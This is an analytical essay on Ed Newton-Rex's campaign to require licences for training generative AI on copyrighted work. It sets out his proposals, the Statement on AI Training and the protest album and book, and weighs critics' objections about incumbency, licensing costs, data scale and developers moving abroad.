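# Objections to Ed Newton-Rex's campaign against unlicensed AI training, and his replies

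## What does Ed Newton-Rex want, and who disagrees with him?

Ed Newton-Rex is a British composer and former AI executive who campaigns against training generative AI on copyrighted work without permission. Generative AI systems produce text, images, music or video. Developers train them on enormous collections of existing works, and most have not asked the creators. Newton-Rex thinks the law should require them to ask. His opponents reply that such a rule would let the largest companies dominate the field, that it would slow or block AI development, and that it is based on a mistaken idea of what training is.

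Newton-Rex came to the issue from the AI industry, where he co-founded Jukedeck, an early company that generated music for videos, podcasts and games. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, bought it in 2019 (The Art Newspaper, 2024). He later ran the audio team at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. In September 2023 his team released Stable Audio, a music generator trained only on recordings that Stability had licensed. Stability did not limit itself to licensed work elsewhere, because it maintained that training on copyrighted works is "fair use", a US doctrine that excuses some copying without permission. Newton-Rex resigned over this before the end of 2023, writing on X that he was leaving "because I don't agree with the company's opinion" (quoted in DailyAI's *Ed Newton-Rex, ex-VP of Audio at Stability AI, announces “Fairly Trained”*).

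### Training, licences and exceptions

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, by running example data through it. For a text model, the program feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Before training, the developer has to download and store the works, often more than once. This involves copyright, which gives the owner the exclusive right to authorise copies. The finished model consists of weights rather than stored files, but it can retain some examples closely enough to reproduce them, which engineers call memorisation.

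A licence is the owner's permission to use a work, on terms both sides agree. The developer may pay a fee in advance or promise the owner part of its later income (a revenue share). Some owners openly license their work, which lets anyone reuse it, and developers often combine this data with public domain works, which have no copyright. Developers can also use synthetic data, which is generated by an AI model, but it can still raise copyright problems because that model was trained on data too.

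A developer who trains on copyrighted work without a licence needs an exception to copyright. In the United States the relevant exception is fair use, which judges apply case by case. They weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for the original. Inference Magazine's *Bohemians at the Gate* describes the market effect as typically the most important factor and gives the example of Hiroshi Kawano, an artist who worked out statistical relationships between the elements of Mondrian's paintings and used them to make new pictures. The magazine expects a court would call that fair use, because nobody who wanted a Mondrian would have bought a Kawano instead.

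Newton-Rex's case depends on the same factor, but he claims the opposite facts. In *How AI Models Steal Creative Work*, a talk at TED AI in San Francisco, Newton-Rex (2024) argued that models trained on stock images or music for television produce more of the same, which competes with the originals. He cited the artist Kelly McKernan, whose income fell by a third after a dataset containing their work was used to train a popular image model. He also cited a white paper in which the freelance platform Upwork found that generative AI had cut demand for freelance writing by 8 percent.

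This is decent evidence that AI competes with writers and artists, though one artist's income is an anecdote. It is weaker evidence about licensing. In the same talk, Newton-Rex told developers that licensing their data would give them models "just as capable, just as powerful". Such models would also compete with writers and artists. A licence would let McKernan refuse or be paid, but it would not end the competition.

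Other countries write their exceptions into statute, including exceptions for text and data mining, which let people copy works for computer analysis without permission. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research. The European Union's also covers commercial users, unless the owner has opted out, for instance by placing a file on a website with instructions for automated crawlers to keep away. In December 2024 the UK government proposed something close to the European model, and most of Newton-Rex's campaigning in Britain has opposed that proposal.

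### What he asks for

Newton-Rex wants developers to get permission before they train on people's work. In his essay *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* he calls opt-in consent the only reasonable way forward, and he rejects opt-outs partly because a composer cannot attach one to every copy of a piece that other people have put online. He would apply the rule to all developers, whatever their size, and to all models, whatever their purpose. He would also extend it to synthetic data, so that a company could not avoid it by training on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

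He also wants the law to require developers to publicly disclose their training data, in enough detail for any outsider to understand what they used. They would have to list the datasets, the parties to licensing deals, the crawlers, and the addresses the crawlers visited and when. He would not accept a summary or a confidential filing with a regulator, because rights holders could not use either to find their own work. Developers could keep private how they filter and process the data.

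Newton-Rex also opposes any new copyright exception for AI training, with or without an opt-out. He wants Britain to keep its current statute and enforce it, because he thinks the law is already clear: the only exception for text and data mining is for non-commercial research, so commercial training needs a licence. That is a natural reading of the statute, but no court has confirmed it, so it remains his opinion of how a court would rule. Getty Images' suit against Stability AI could have tested it. *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that Getty dropped its main copyright claims during the trial after accepting that there was no evidence of training in Britain. The judge then rejected its remaining, secondary copyright claims, holding that the model did not store or reproduce Getty's images. An appeal is under way, and Britain still has no binding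 precedent on whether unlicensed training infringes copyright.

Newton-Rex wants AI companies to pay for training data, as they already pay for engineers and computing power. "I'm not arguing that all AI development should be halted," he told the TED audience, nor that AI should not exist. He does not insist on large upfront fees, and he accepts Britain's existing copyright exception for non-commercial research as long as companies do not use it to avoid licensing data for commercial work.

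After leaving Stability, he founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies whose training practices he accepts. It launched in January 2024 with nine certified companies, working in image, music and singing-voice generation, and had certified 18 by that October. He said in Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright* that people kept asking him where to find companies that licensed their data, and that a certificate seemed the quickest way to show them.

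The rule is short. Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, every item of training data must fall into one of these categories:

- data that someone with the necessary rights supplied for training, under a contract
- data under an open licence that suits the use
- data in the public domain worldwide
- data that the developer fully owns

The same test applies to any outside model the company builds on and to any model that generated its synthetic data. A model cannot qualify if the company relies on fair use to train it. Applicants must also check their suppliers' rights and keep records of what they used in each training run. In the first year a company pays between $650 and $6,500, depending on its revenue.

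The certificate does not require that anyone was paid. Fairly Trained's *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* explains that once a developer has to ask permission, the owner can demand money, credit or anything else in return. But consent need not come from the person who made the work, since a licence from a record label or a stock-image library also counts.

Stable Audio's recordings came from AudioSparx, a stock-music library that let its members opt out of its deal with Stability. About 10 percent did. In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, Newton-Rex cites that figure as proof that most people miss their chance to object, and he is probably right. But it also means that most of the musicians behind his own licensed model took part through the library's agreement, without saying yes themselves. Fairly Trained concedes that creators disagree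 about whether a company's consent is enough, and describes its certificate as a way to distinguish developers who license from those who scrape. The certificate would be much weaker as a guarantee that each artist consented.

Large rights holders like the scheme. Universal Music Group endorsed it at the launch, and Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, sits on its advisory committee. Their support will not reassure critics who think licensing mostly enriches such companies.

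### The Statement, the album and the book

The best-known part of Newton-Rex's campaign is the Statement on AI Training, a single sentence he wrote and published on 22 October 2024, the day of his TED talk. It describes the unlicensed use of creative works to train generative AI as "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works" that "must not be permitted". He announced 11,000 signatures during the talk. Within days the total had passed 25,000, according to Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI*, and in 2025 Publishers Weekly put it at nearly 50,000. The signatories include the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, the actor Julianne Moore and all five members of Radiohead.

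Anyone could sign, so the total measures how many people he could mobilise, not what share of creators agree with him. The sentence also covers less than his programme. It doesn't mention disclosure or whether a record label may consent on a musician's behalf, so someone could sincerely sign it and still disagree with him about both.

The silent album, *Is This What We Want?*, was aimed more specifically at the government's proposed exception. It came out on 25 February 2025, while the government was considering the proposal, and credits more than 1,000 British musicians, including Kate Bush and Damon Albarn. It consists of 47 minutes of background noise from empty studios and performance spaces. The twelve track titles form the sentence "The British Government must not legalise music theft to ..." It reached number 38 on the UK album downloads chart, and a vinyl edition followed in November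 with an extra track of near-silence from Paul McCartney.

In March 2026 he did the same for books. *Don't Steal This Book*, which volunteers and authors handed out at the London Book Fair, contains only the names of its contributors, about 10,000 writers according to downthetubes. Mouriquand (2026) reported for Euronews that the back cover carries the album's message, with "book theft" in place of "music theft".

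About a week later, on 18 March, the government announced that an exception with an opt-out was no longer its preferred option. Musicians, newspapers and members of the House of Lords had been attacking the policy for more than a year, and nobody can say how much of the retreat was Newton-Rex's doing. He has not won the rest of what he asked for. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee covering culture and media, complained in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026), dated 13 October, that ministers had not yet said what regulation they intended, and asked which of them was now responsible for the subject. The government has promised only to look at best practice on disclosure, as part of a wider review. It gave that answer in August to Edward Phelan's parliamentary petition *Protect creators' rights*, which calls for a legal duty to disclose.

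### The opponents

Newton-Rex's most direct quarrel was with Stability AI, where he worked until he left over its reading of fair use. Stability is also an open-model developer, one of the companies and volunteer groups that publish their models' weights for others to download and build on, as it did with Stable Diffusion. Newton-Rex's other direct adversary is the British government, which both the album and the book name.

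Most of the other critics argue against the policy, or against someone else who supports it. The most prominent digital rights group among them is the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties organisation. Noble and McSherry (2026) warn on its behalf in *EFF to Courts* that using copyright against AI training would lock in existing gatekeepers, and they return to the theme in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (McSherry and Noble, 2026). They are writing about the lawsuits now before American judges.

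Technology policy institutes have concentrated on legislation. The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argues in *Rebooting Copyright* that British copyright law is too unclear and is impeding innovation, which contradicts Newton-Rex's account of the same law. In the United States, Hogg and Garcia (2026), in *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*, challenged a separate campaign that closely resembles his, in which nearly 1,000 artists signed a *New York Times* advertisement accusing AI companies of theft. Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won’t Make Anything “Fair”* also responds to a campaign other than his, the "Make it Fair" covers that British newspapers ran in early 2025.

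The trade bodies and legal scholars made their arguments before Newton-Rex wrote his Statement, so they were not responding to it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training is generally fair use. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argued in their 2021 law review article *Fair Learning* that copyright should usually let machines copy works in order to learn from them.

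The American government has since joined this side. On 1 September 2026, in the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI and Microsoft, the Department of Justice asked a Manhattan court to treat training large language models as fair use. The department warned that a stricter approach would slow scientific progress and weaken national security, Oscar Guinea reports in Encompass' *Copyright Is becoming industrial policy*. This is a more serious obstacle for Newton-Rex than opposition from any think tank, because his position in the United States depends on judges rejecting the fair use defence.

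Newton-Rex seldom addresses his replies to a particular critic either. In the TED talk he goes through the standard objections (that licensing is impractical, that only big companies could afford it, that people learn from copyrighted work without a licence) and attributes most of them to "AI companies" in general. So his reply may closely answer an argument from the Electronic Frontier Foundation even though neither side was writing to the other, and sometimes he responds to a cruder version of an objection than its best advocates make.

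## Would a licensing requirement favour the largest companies?

EFF's fullest statement of this objection is *AI and Copyright: Expanding Copyright Hurts Everyone* (2025), which doesn't mention Newton-Rex. It argues that a general-purpose model trains on billions of works, mostly copied from the open web, and that a developer that needed permission would have to find the owners, agree terms with each of them and pay them. A small company that wanted the same data as a large one would have to do just as much searching and negotiating with far less money. EFF concludes that only companies that already own a big library, or can afford to license one, could build such models. Those that can afford a licence include the technology giants that copyright campaigners most want to restrain.

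EFF says much the same about academics who use machine learning to analyse large collections. In Britain, Newton-Rex's position gives them some protection, because he accepts the existing exception for non-commercial research. American researchers rely on fair use, so a ruling that narrows it for OpenAI could narrow it for them too. McSherry and Noble made this the main point of a brief EFF filed in the OpenAI litigation in October 2026, on behalf of people who aren't represented in the case.

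Some evidence suggests that permission is hard to get even for a rich company. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a staff analysis of a bill on training data, reports that Meta opened talks with several publishers to license books for its Llama models, found licensing harder than it had expected, and turned to pirate libraries instead. If Meta gave up, a start-up would presumably have struggled too. But Meta could also get the books for free, which gave it a good reason not to persist with a difficult negotiation. Newton-Rex would stress this point. He told a House of Lords inquiry in December 2025 that the main obstacle was AI companies' "lack of volition", according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025).

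A copyright owner can also refuse to license at any price. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that wanted to build an AI tool for legal research, asked to license material from Westlaw, one of the two dominant legal research services, and was refused. Ross then bought legal memos that a third party had made from Westlaw's summaries, and Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, sued. EFF says the lawsuit put Ross out of business. In 2025 a federal judge rejected Ross's fair use defence, partly because Ross had set out to compete with Westlaw.

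Ross is EFF's best example, because it was willing to pay and no payment scheme would have helped it. Newton-Rex wants owners to have the power to refuse, so that an illustrator need not help train a competitor. A dominant company can use the same power to avoid helping its own competitors. EFF's own remedy for dominance is stronger antitrust enforcement, which a government could adopt as easily with a licensing requirement as without one.

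### What a licence costs

Newton-Rex's main reply is that small companies can license data without paying a large fee in advance. He told the TED audience that small start-ups are the ones "bothering to license all their data", often in return for a share of revenue. He told the Lords committee that HarperCollins had been licensing books to AI companies for $5,000 each, and that his own team at Stability had licensed 800,000 songs for a share of revenue.

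The cost of licensing to a small company would depend heavily on how many books it used. The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books* identifies Microsoft as the buyer in the HarperCollins deal and says the licence runs for three years. Newton-Rex also told the committee that OpenAI trained GPT-1, its first GPT model, on 7,087 self-published books. At $5,000 each, those books would cost about $35.4 million. He also mentioned Books3, a later collection of almost 200,000 pirated books. At the same price, licensing those would cost about $1 billion, as much as he says the richest companies spend on an entire model.

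These totals are probably too high. HarperCollins is a major publisher and Microsoft was paying for selected titles, so a self-published novel would presumably cost less. But even at a tenth of the price, the smaller collection would cost $3.5 million, and that collection is tiny by current standards. The California analysis cites a report that GPT-4 trained on roughly 10 trillion words. At 100,000 words each, 200,000 books supply 20 billion words, or 0.2 percent of that. Buying all 10 trillion at HarperCollins's rate of five cents a word would cost $500 billion. Nobody will pay that, and most web pages aren't worth as much per word as a published book. A developer of a general-purpose model would need some other arrangement for most of its text.

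Under a revenue share, a developer owes little until it has customers. Paying $5,000 upfront for each of Stability's 800,000 songs would have cost $4 billion. Newton-Rex didn't tell the committee what percentage Stability promised, but at 10 percent, a start-up with $1 million in revenue would pay $100,000, or 12.5 cents a song. If its revenue reached $100 million, it would pay $12.50 a song.

Newton-Rex is right that a licensing requirement needn't mean a huge upfront payment. But revenue share moves the risk from the developer to the copyright owners, who have to agree to it. A stock-music library may be glad to. A publisher that can get $5,000 a book from Microsoft has less reason to accept a percentage of a start-up's uncertain income. Revenue share also doesn't remove the cost of finding owners and negotiating with them. Stability got its 800,000 songs through a deal with one company,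 but no single company can license the open web.

A collective licence might come closer. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells British organisations blanket licences to copy from books and magazines, told the same inquiry that it planned one for AI training on text. Authors and publishers would opt in, and a developer could get permission from many of them at once. The agency's general counsel, Serena Dederding, who gave evidence beside Newton-Rex and in favour of licensing, conceded that direct deals so far had tended to be between larger developers and larger publishers or media companies.

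### Small companies that already license

Newton-Rex cites the companies certified by Fairly Trained as proof that small developers can comply with a licensing requirement. He described several of the 18 companies' models in his TED talk: a voice model built from individually licensed voices, a music model with licences for more than 40 catalogues, and a language model that uses only public domain and licensed text. He presented the companies as small start-ups but gave no figures for their staff or revenue.

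These examples show that a small company can license everything it uses, at least for some products, but they are weaker evidence about general-purpose models. A company can build a music generator from a few dozen catalogues, and Newton-Rex told the committee that AI music companies license more than others do because record labels are quick to sue and many of the staff are musicians. A company that wants to compete with ChatGPT needs text on almost every subject, from far more owners. The certified language model comes closest to being a counterexample, but Newton-Rex didn't claim that it competes with the leading chatbots.

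His point about investors is more persuasive. He said he knew of specific cases in which an investor had turned down a company because it licensed its training data, asking how it could compete with rivals that didn't. He named neither the companies nor the investors, but the reasoning is plausible. While some developers take data for free, those that pay for it are at a disadvantage, and a start-up is less able to absorb that than Google is. A licensing requirement that applied to everyone would remove the disadvantage.

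A licensing requirement would put start-ups that pay on the same footing as start-ups that scrape, but Microsoft could still outbid them for the best catalogues. If courts or regulators enforced the requirement only from now on, established companies would also keep the models they had already trained on unlicensed work, while newcomers would have to pay from the start. Whether licensing helps small firms therefore depends a good deal on what happens to the older models.

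### The closing of the web

Newton-Rex also argues that unlicensed training is bad for new entrants because it leads publishers to restrict AI crawlers. In the TED talk he cited the Data Provenance Initiative, which examined 14,000 websites commonly used in training sets. Among the domains most valuable for training, the share restricted by opt-outs or terms of service rose from 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in one year.

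This is a serious problem, and it affects latecomers most. A company that crawled those sites early still has its copies, whereas a new one is blocked. Under a licensing requirement, the newcomer would have to pay for the same articles, so it would gain only if publishers offered terms it could afford. Researchers and archives that don't train commercial models are the most likely to benefit. Blanket restrictions obstruct them too, and publishers would have less need for those restrictions if they trusted the law to protect them.

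### Models given away free

A revenue-share agreement would pay rights holders nothing if the developer of an open model never earned anything from it, which may well happen. Others may build profitable products on the model, but the developer has no claim on their income unless the model's licence includes one, and it would then have to find them to collect the money.

Newton-Rex didn't address this problem in either the TED talk or his Lords evidence, but he did tell the committee why he worries about free projects. EleutherAI, which he called "very admirable in many ways", wanted researchers to have access to the kind of data that large companies kept to themselves, so it compiled a public dataset, the Pile, which included Books3. He said Meta, Apple, Nvidia, Salesforce and Bloomberg then all used Books3. Similarly, a separate organisation, LAION, compiled the 5 billion images behind Stability's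 Stable Diffusion.

If the law exempted anyone who gave data or models away, a large company could let a volunteer group do the copying and then use the result. That is a strong reason not to write a simple exemption for free projects, but it doesn't solve the problem of how a volunteer group would pay. The group could raise money for fees, ask owners to donate their work, or use only public domain and openly licensed data. In his talk, Newton-Rex pointed to Common Corpus, a public domain collection of 500 billion words. The incumbency objection still largely stands for open-model developers, because a licensing requirement would leave them with a narrower choice of data than companies that can pay.

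### Who receives the money

Even if small developers could afford licences, the payments might not reach artists. In a Techdirt article on the newspapers' "Make it Fair" campaign, Glyn Moody argues that nobody can tell which works contributed to a particular output, so payments would have to follow each work's share of the training data. With so many works, each share would be tiny. He says AI companies would pay collecting societies or corporate rights holders in bulk, and he sees "no chance that creators would benefit significantly".

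Moody cites as a precedent the EU's "link tax", a right to payment meant to help press publishers and journalists when search engines showed extracts from their articles. He says few member states implemented the provision on the journalists' share. EFF gives a similar example from music. Google reportedly paid a single label more than $400 million, and Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18 percent of the company, yet labels frequently failed to pass such money on to artists.

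HarperCollins's deal is a partial answer. Authors could accept or decline, and the publisher gave them half of the $5,000 per title. Mary Rasenberger, head of the Authors Guild, told Publishers Weekly (2024) that some authors might have ten titles with HarperCollins, which would bring them "meaningful money". Ten titles would earn $25,000. The deal is less attractive for a picture book, because the author and the illustrator get $1,250 each, as Literary Hub complained, and the publisher had told writers that it could not negotiate individually. Moody's "no chance" is too strong for authors whose books Microsoft wants. His objection is stronger for the millions of people whose photographs and posts make up the rest of a training set.

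Newton-Rex replies that small payments are normal in licensing and that creators still want them. There is some support for this. Reema Selhi of DACS, a British society that collects royalties for visual artists, told the Lords committee that 84 percent of the 1,000 artists it surveyed would license their work if paid. The figure doesn't show how little they would accept or whether anyone would buy, and DACS had found no AI company willing to pay for its own bank of about 200,000 images. Selhi thought the companies expected to find such pictures free elsewhere, which a licensing requirement would change.

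A price high enough to give an author a worthwhile sum is more than a start-up can pay across a large collection, and a revenue share that a start-up can pay may give a musician a few cents. Newton-Rex can reasonably answer that consent matters to artists even when the money doesn't. But he cannot use the HarperCollins price to show that creators will do well and the revenue share to show that start-ups will, because these are separate deals.

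### Training records and California's A.B. 412

Critics also expect paperwork to burden small firms. The leading example is A.B. 412, a California bill that, as first drafted, would have made AI developers document the copyrighted works they trained on and give owners a list on request. It would not have required developers to get a licence. In *California's A.B. 412*, written for EFF, Mullin (2025) attacked the bill as an "impossible standard" that could crush start-ups.

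EFF (2026) explained why in a letter to the state senate on 1 June, responding to the 28 May version of the bill. The US Copyright Office has no way to search its register in bulk. It registers many photographs and newspapers in groups, with little information about the individual items. One image on Flickr may be registered while the next is not, and an owner may register a work after the developer has checked. In an article three days later, EFF added that software companies can register code without revealing it to the public. Large companies would hire lawyers and compliance staff to deal with these problems, but small ones usually couldn't.

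Newton-Rex told the Lords almost the opposite of what EFF says about record-keeping, though he was discussing British policy and not replying to EFF. When Viscount Colville said that developers found it very expensive to collect the web addresses of their training data, Newton-Rex answered that they already had them. He argued that companies record where they got their data because they will want to train another model without starting over. OpenAI's paper on GPT-1 named the book collection it used, and for GPT-2 the company published a list of the top 1,000 web domains in its training data. EleutherAI published the Pile in full.

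He proposes judging disclosure by whether an outsider could rebuild the dataset from what the developer has published. That would require the filtering rules as well as the list of sources.

EFF and Newton-Rex can both be right, because they are talking about different records. A developer may know that it downloaded a photograph from a certain page on 3 May but not who took it or whether they registered it. EFF objected to a duty to identify the photographer and check for a registration. Newton-Rex asks only for the record of the download, and leaves photographers to look for their own work. EFF's argument about impossible records therefore does little to weaken his disclosure proposal.

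This is a bigger problem for Newton-Rex's licensing requirement, because a developer that can't identify the photographer can't ask for permission. A cautious developer would drop the picture and license a catalogue from a company such as Getty Images, and that would again favour large rights holders.

Newton-Rex also overstates how easy disclosure would be for everyone. Developers who adapt another company's model, including the independent developers EFF's letter mentions, may never have seen its training data. They could disclose what they added, but they would depend on the original developer for the rest.

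California's legislators removed much of what EFF had called impossible. Even the May version covered only works that a developer knew it had used. The final text, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025) as amended on 30 June 2026, does not require developers to compile a list in advance. A copyright owner would submit registration numbers, and the developer would have 30 days to search its datasets for those works. The bill exempts models trained only on freely available public datasets, and models whose developers licensed all the registered works they used. The first exemption would have covered many open-source projects.

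The search could still be demanding. It had to find copies even if someone had cropped, resized or excerpted them. A developer that missed the deadline risked owing $1,000 for each further day, though it would get a 30-day warning before any lawsuit. A coalition of the bill's opponents told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the burden would fall disproportionately on smaller AI companies and start-ups. This is plausible because building a reliable search tool would take up a larger share of a small firm's budget.

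The bill did not become law. It passed the Assembly in 2025 and two Senate committees in June 2026, but the Appropriations Committee held it back on 13 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 412*. The legislative session has since ended, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) confirms, so supporters would need a new bill. An earlier California law still requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, but that would not satisfy Newton-Rex.

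## Would a licensing requirement slow AI development?

Newton-Rex accepts that a licensing requirement would slow AI developers in the short term. "Licensing is hard work," he told them in his TED talk, but he said they would end up with models as capable as the ones they build now. His critics doubt they would. Some argue that nobody can license enough data to train a leading model. Others argue that finding the data's owners and negotiating with them would take too long, or that developers would train in a country with looser rules.

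### Is there enough data to license?

Matthew Sag, an American law professor, makes the best case that there isn't enough text to license. In a November 2025 ProMarket article that doesn't name Newton-Rex, he begins with the size of the training sets. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Sag and Peter Yu calculated that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce that much text, which is some 47 million tokens a year. At that rate, a century of articles from each of thirty newspapers would supply about 140 billion tokens, or about 1 percent of what Llama 3 used.

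Most of the rest belongs to people who each own very little. Sag argues that OpenAI could make a deal with Condé Nast because its many magazines together are valuable for training a model, while a single book or post adds almost nothing and isn't worth negotiating over. He doesn't think a collecting society would solve this. The American music society ASCAP can divide its income because it has data on which songs get played, and it doesn't pay members who have earned less than the payment would cost to send. A society for text would have no such record, so it would have to split its money equally among everyone who ever posted online. Glyn Moody raised the same problem about payments.

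Newton-Rex points to the deals that companies have already signed. He counted 27 major ones in the year before his talk, and in December 2025 he told the Communications and Digital Committee that there had been at least 30 before 2025, plus many unreported ones. Smaller owners are licensing their work too. In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Independent Publishers' Guild reports that 39 percent of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active talks. In *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible*, Stratton (2025) disputes the claim that licensing is impossible, though Sag considers publishers' works the easiest part of the problem.

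Some of these deals may have little to do with permission to train. Sag points out that Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts and couldn't sue over them, so Google and OpenAI were mostly paying it for access. OpenAI's agreements with the publishers Axel Springer and News Corp gave it access to paywalled content and let ChatGPT summarise their articles. Reema Selhi of the artists' society DACS made a similar point about pictures to the Communications and Digital Committee. She described Getty's agreement with the AI search company Perplexity as a purchase of content, which is different from a copyright licence. The number of deals is therefore a poor measure of how much training data developers can license.

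Sag openly acknowledges that his argument depends on leading models needing data on the scale of the web. His real disagreement with Newton-Rex is over whether they need that much.

### Would the models be as capable?

Newton-Rex proposes licensing what media companies and data marketplaces will sell, adding public domain text, and expanding the result with synthetic data. For public domain text, he cites Common Corpus. It held 500 billion words at the time of his talk, about a twentieth of the roughly 10 trillion reported for the training data of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

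A word count is a crude measure, since a model probably learns more from a good textbook than from the same number of words of spam. But free text has weaknesses too. A paper that Onward, a British centre-right think tank, published as its author's own opinion cites the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski's warning that public domain and openly licensed collections can skew towards white, Western and male perspectives. Books in the public domain are also mostly old, because copyright lasts for decades after an author's death.

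The most useful test so far came from EleutherAI, the group that had put pirated books in the Pile. In 2025 it and its collaborators released the Common Pile, a collection of public domain and openly licensed text, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, both called Comma. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing.

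This is good evidence for Newton-Rex at that scale, since clean data didn't cripple the models. But Llama 1 and 2 were two years old by then, and the larger Comma run used 2 trillion tokens against Llama 3's 15 trillion. The Tony Blair Institute also cites KL3M, a "fairly trained" model with 3.7 billion parameters that does useful administrative work on legal and financial documents. GPT-4 reportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), a staff paper from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee for a California hearing. Sag thinks small or specialised models are no evidence of whether licensing could supply a leading one. That goes too far, because Comma does show that a developer can reach a respectable standard without unlicensed text, though not that the same method keeps working when the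 developer needs ten times as much.

Neither model was built quite the way Newton-Rex imagines, by a rich company that licenses everything it can and adds open data. Such a company would have far more to work with than EleutherAI did. His "just as capable" claim is a prediction about what that company could do, and he offered no example of a company that had done it.

#### Synthetic data

Newton-Rex told the TED audience that developers could expand their data with synthetic text, which usually isn't protected by copyright. In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* he calls some synthetic data "copyright laundering", because the model that generated it was trained on other people's work without a licence.

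He can hold both views, since his licensing rule lets a developer use synthetic text from a licensed model. But the restriction to licensed models makes synthetic data a much weaker answer to Sag. The leading general-purpose models are the obvious source of good synthetic text, and his rule would bar developers from using any that trained on unlicensed work. A developer would have to generate its extra data with a weaker model, at least at first, and hope to train a stronger one on the output. He didn't mention this restriction in the talk.

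#### Novels, pop songs and science

Critics often defend unlicensed training by citing AI's potential benefits for medicine. The Trichordist's *You Don’t Need to Steal Art to Cure Cancer* quotes Newton-Rex's reply that "You don't need to train on novels and pop songs" to get AI's benefits in science. The blog, which campaigns for musicians, adds its own example of a Google model that was trained on scientific data and produced a promising result in cancer research.

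The example is weaker than it looks, because the model, which the blog doesn't name, seems to be C2S-Scale, which Google built in 2025 on Gemma, one of its general-purpose language models. Newton-Rex makes a narrower and more defensible point, that a system that analyses proteins or scans has no use for song lyrics. But his licensing rule would also cover scientific papers, which are under copyright too. The Tony Blair Institute complains that the British taxpayer pays for research, pays a publisher to host it, and then pays again for the right to train on it. A medical developer could leave out novels and still face most of that cost.

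### How long would negotiating take?

Newton-Rex hasn't said how long the "short term" would be. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that licensing was "a solved problem" and that AI companies that didn't understand it should hire people who did. When his team at Stability wanted to know what music it could license, it paid a consultant for one afternoon to list the available datasets. Contracts still have to be signed after that, but in music this can be quick because one company may control hundreds of thousands of recordings.

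Pictures take longer to license. Selhi told the same committee that an artist's image may appear on a book cover, inside another book, and in a photograph taken in a gallery. Her society had not yet joined the collective licence that the Copyright Licensing Agency was preparing, because it couldn't tell where AI companies had found the images they used.

Developers have caused some of the delay. Selhi said her society had approached almost every company that makes image generators, and that many had said they would wait for the government's consultation. A clear requirement would give them a reason to stop waiting.

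More time would not help developers license the rest of the web. The Onward paper gives the example of an old blog. Its author may have forgotten it or died, and probably never thought of licensing it. If permission were required, a developer would have to leave the blog out even though nobody had refused. So Newton-Rex is right to call the slowdown temporary for work whose owner will respond to a request. But developers would permanently lose abandoned and anonymous material, and how much that matters depends on whether they can train a good model without it.

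### Would developers go elsewhere?

In April 2025, the Tony Blair Institute published its case for the British government's plan to allow commercial training with an opt-out. It supported the plan partly because Japan and Singapore already had looser rules and a stricter British law might push developers out. It also doubted that a strict law would protect British artists, because a company could copy their work in a country that allowed it, train a model there, and offer the model in Britain. To prevent this, Parliament would have to apply British rules to imported models, and the institute feared that the best ones would then become unavailable.

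The Onward paper prefers a broad exception with no opt-out, and regards the opt-out as second best. It notes that none of the best-known language models is trained in Britain, and that even London-based Stability trains abroad. Because Britain has less than 4 percent of the world economy, the paper predicts that companies will give up British customers before they accept expensive local rules. It also cites an estimate by Julia Willemyns of the Centre for British Progress, another think tank, that even the opt-out plan would cost the country at least £29.9 billion in output over five years. That estimate depends on how much investment copyright law drives away, which is the question in dispute.

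Newton-Rex replied to the Tony Blair Institute on Bluesky. The exchange was unusually personal because the institute's report had reproduced the file on his website that disallows AI crawlers. According to The Digital Insider's *Tony Blair Institute AI copyright report sparks backlash*, he objected that an opt-out would reduce artists' control, because the law already required a licence and some people would miss their chance to object. Whether the law is that clear is disputed. In response to the institute's prediction that developers would make little long-term profit from publicly available data, he pointed to the huge sums that companies such as OpenAI had raised. He also accused the institute of leaving out evidence that AI was replacing creative work, and attacked its plan to tax households for an academic centre that "no one has asked for".

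Newton-Rex's reported criticisms don't address relocation, but he discussed it eight months later when the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned him. Viscount Colville told him that AI companies claimed the European Union's disclosure rules were discouraging them from developing models there. Newton-Rex replied that if a company had stolen half the world's work, he was "perfectly fine with putting them off coming here". This moral argument accepts that some companies might leave.

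Later in the session he argued that copyright law wasn't what had kept the big AI companies out of Britain. He said that Google, Facebook and Twitter, which all came before generative AI, weren't built there either. This is a good reason to doubt that a copyright exception would produce a British OpenAI, but it doesn't show that copyright has no effect on a company choosing between two countries today.

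The UK government reached a conclusion fairly close to Newton-Rex's. Large developers said they already trained outside the country, usually in the United States. They also had to consider energy costs, computing infrastructure and support for start-ups, and officials concluded that an exception with an opt-out might not be decisive for many of them. Even the Tony Blair Institute concedes that Britain lacks computing power and talent and has expensive energy.

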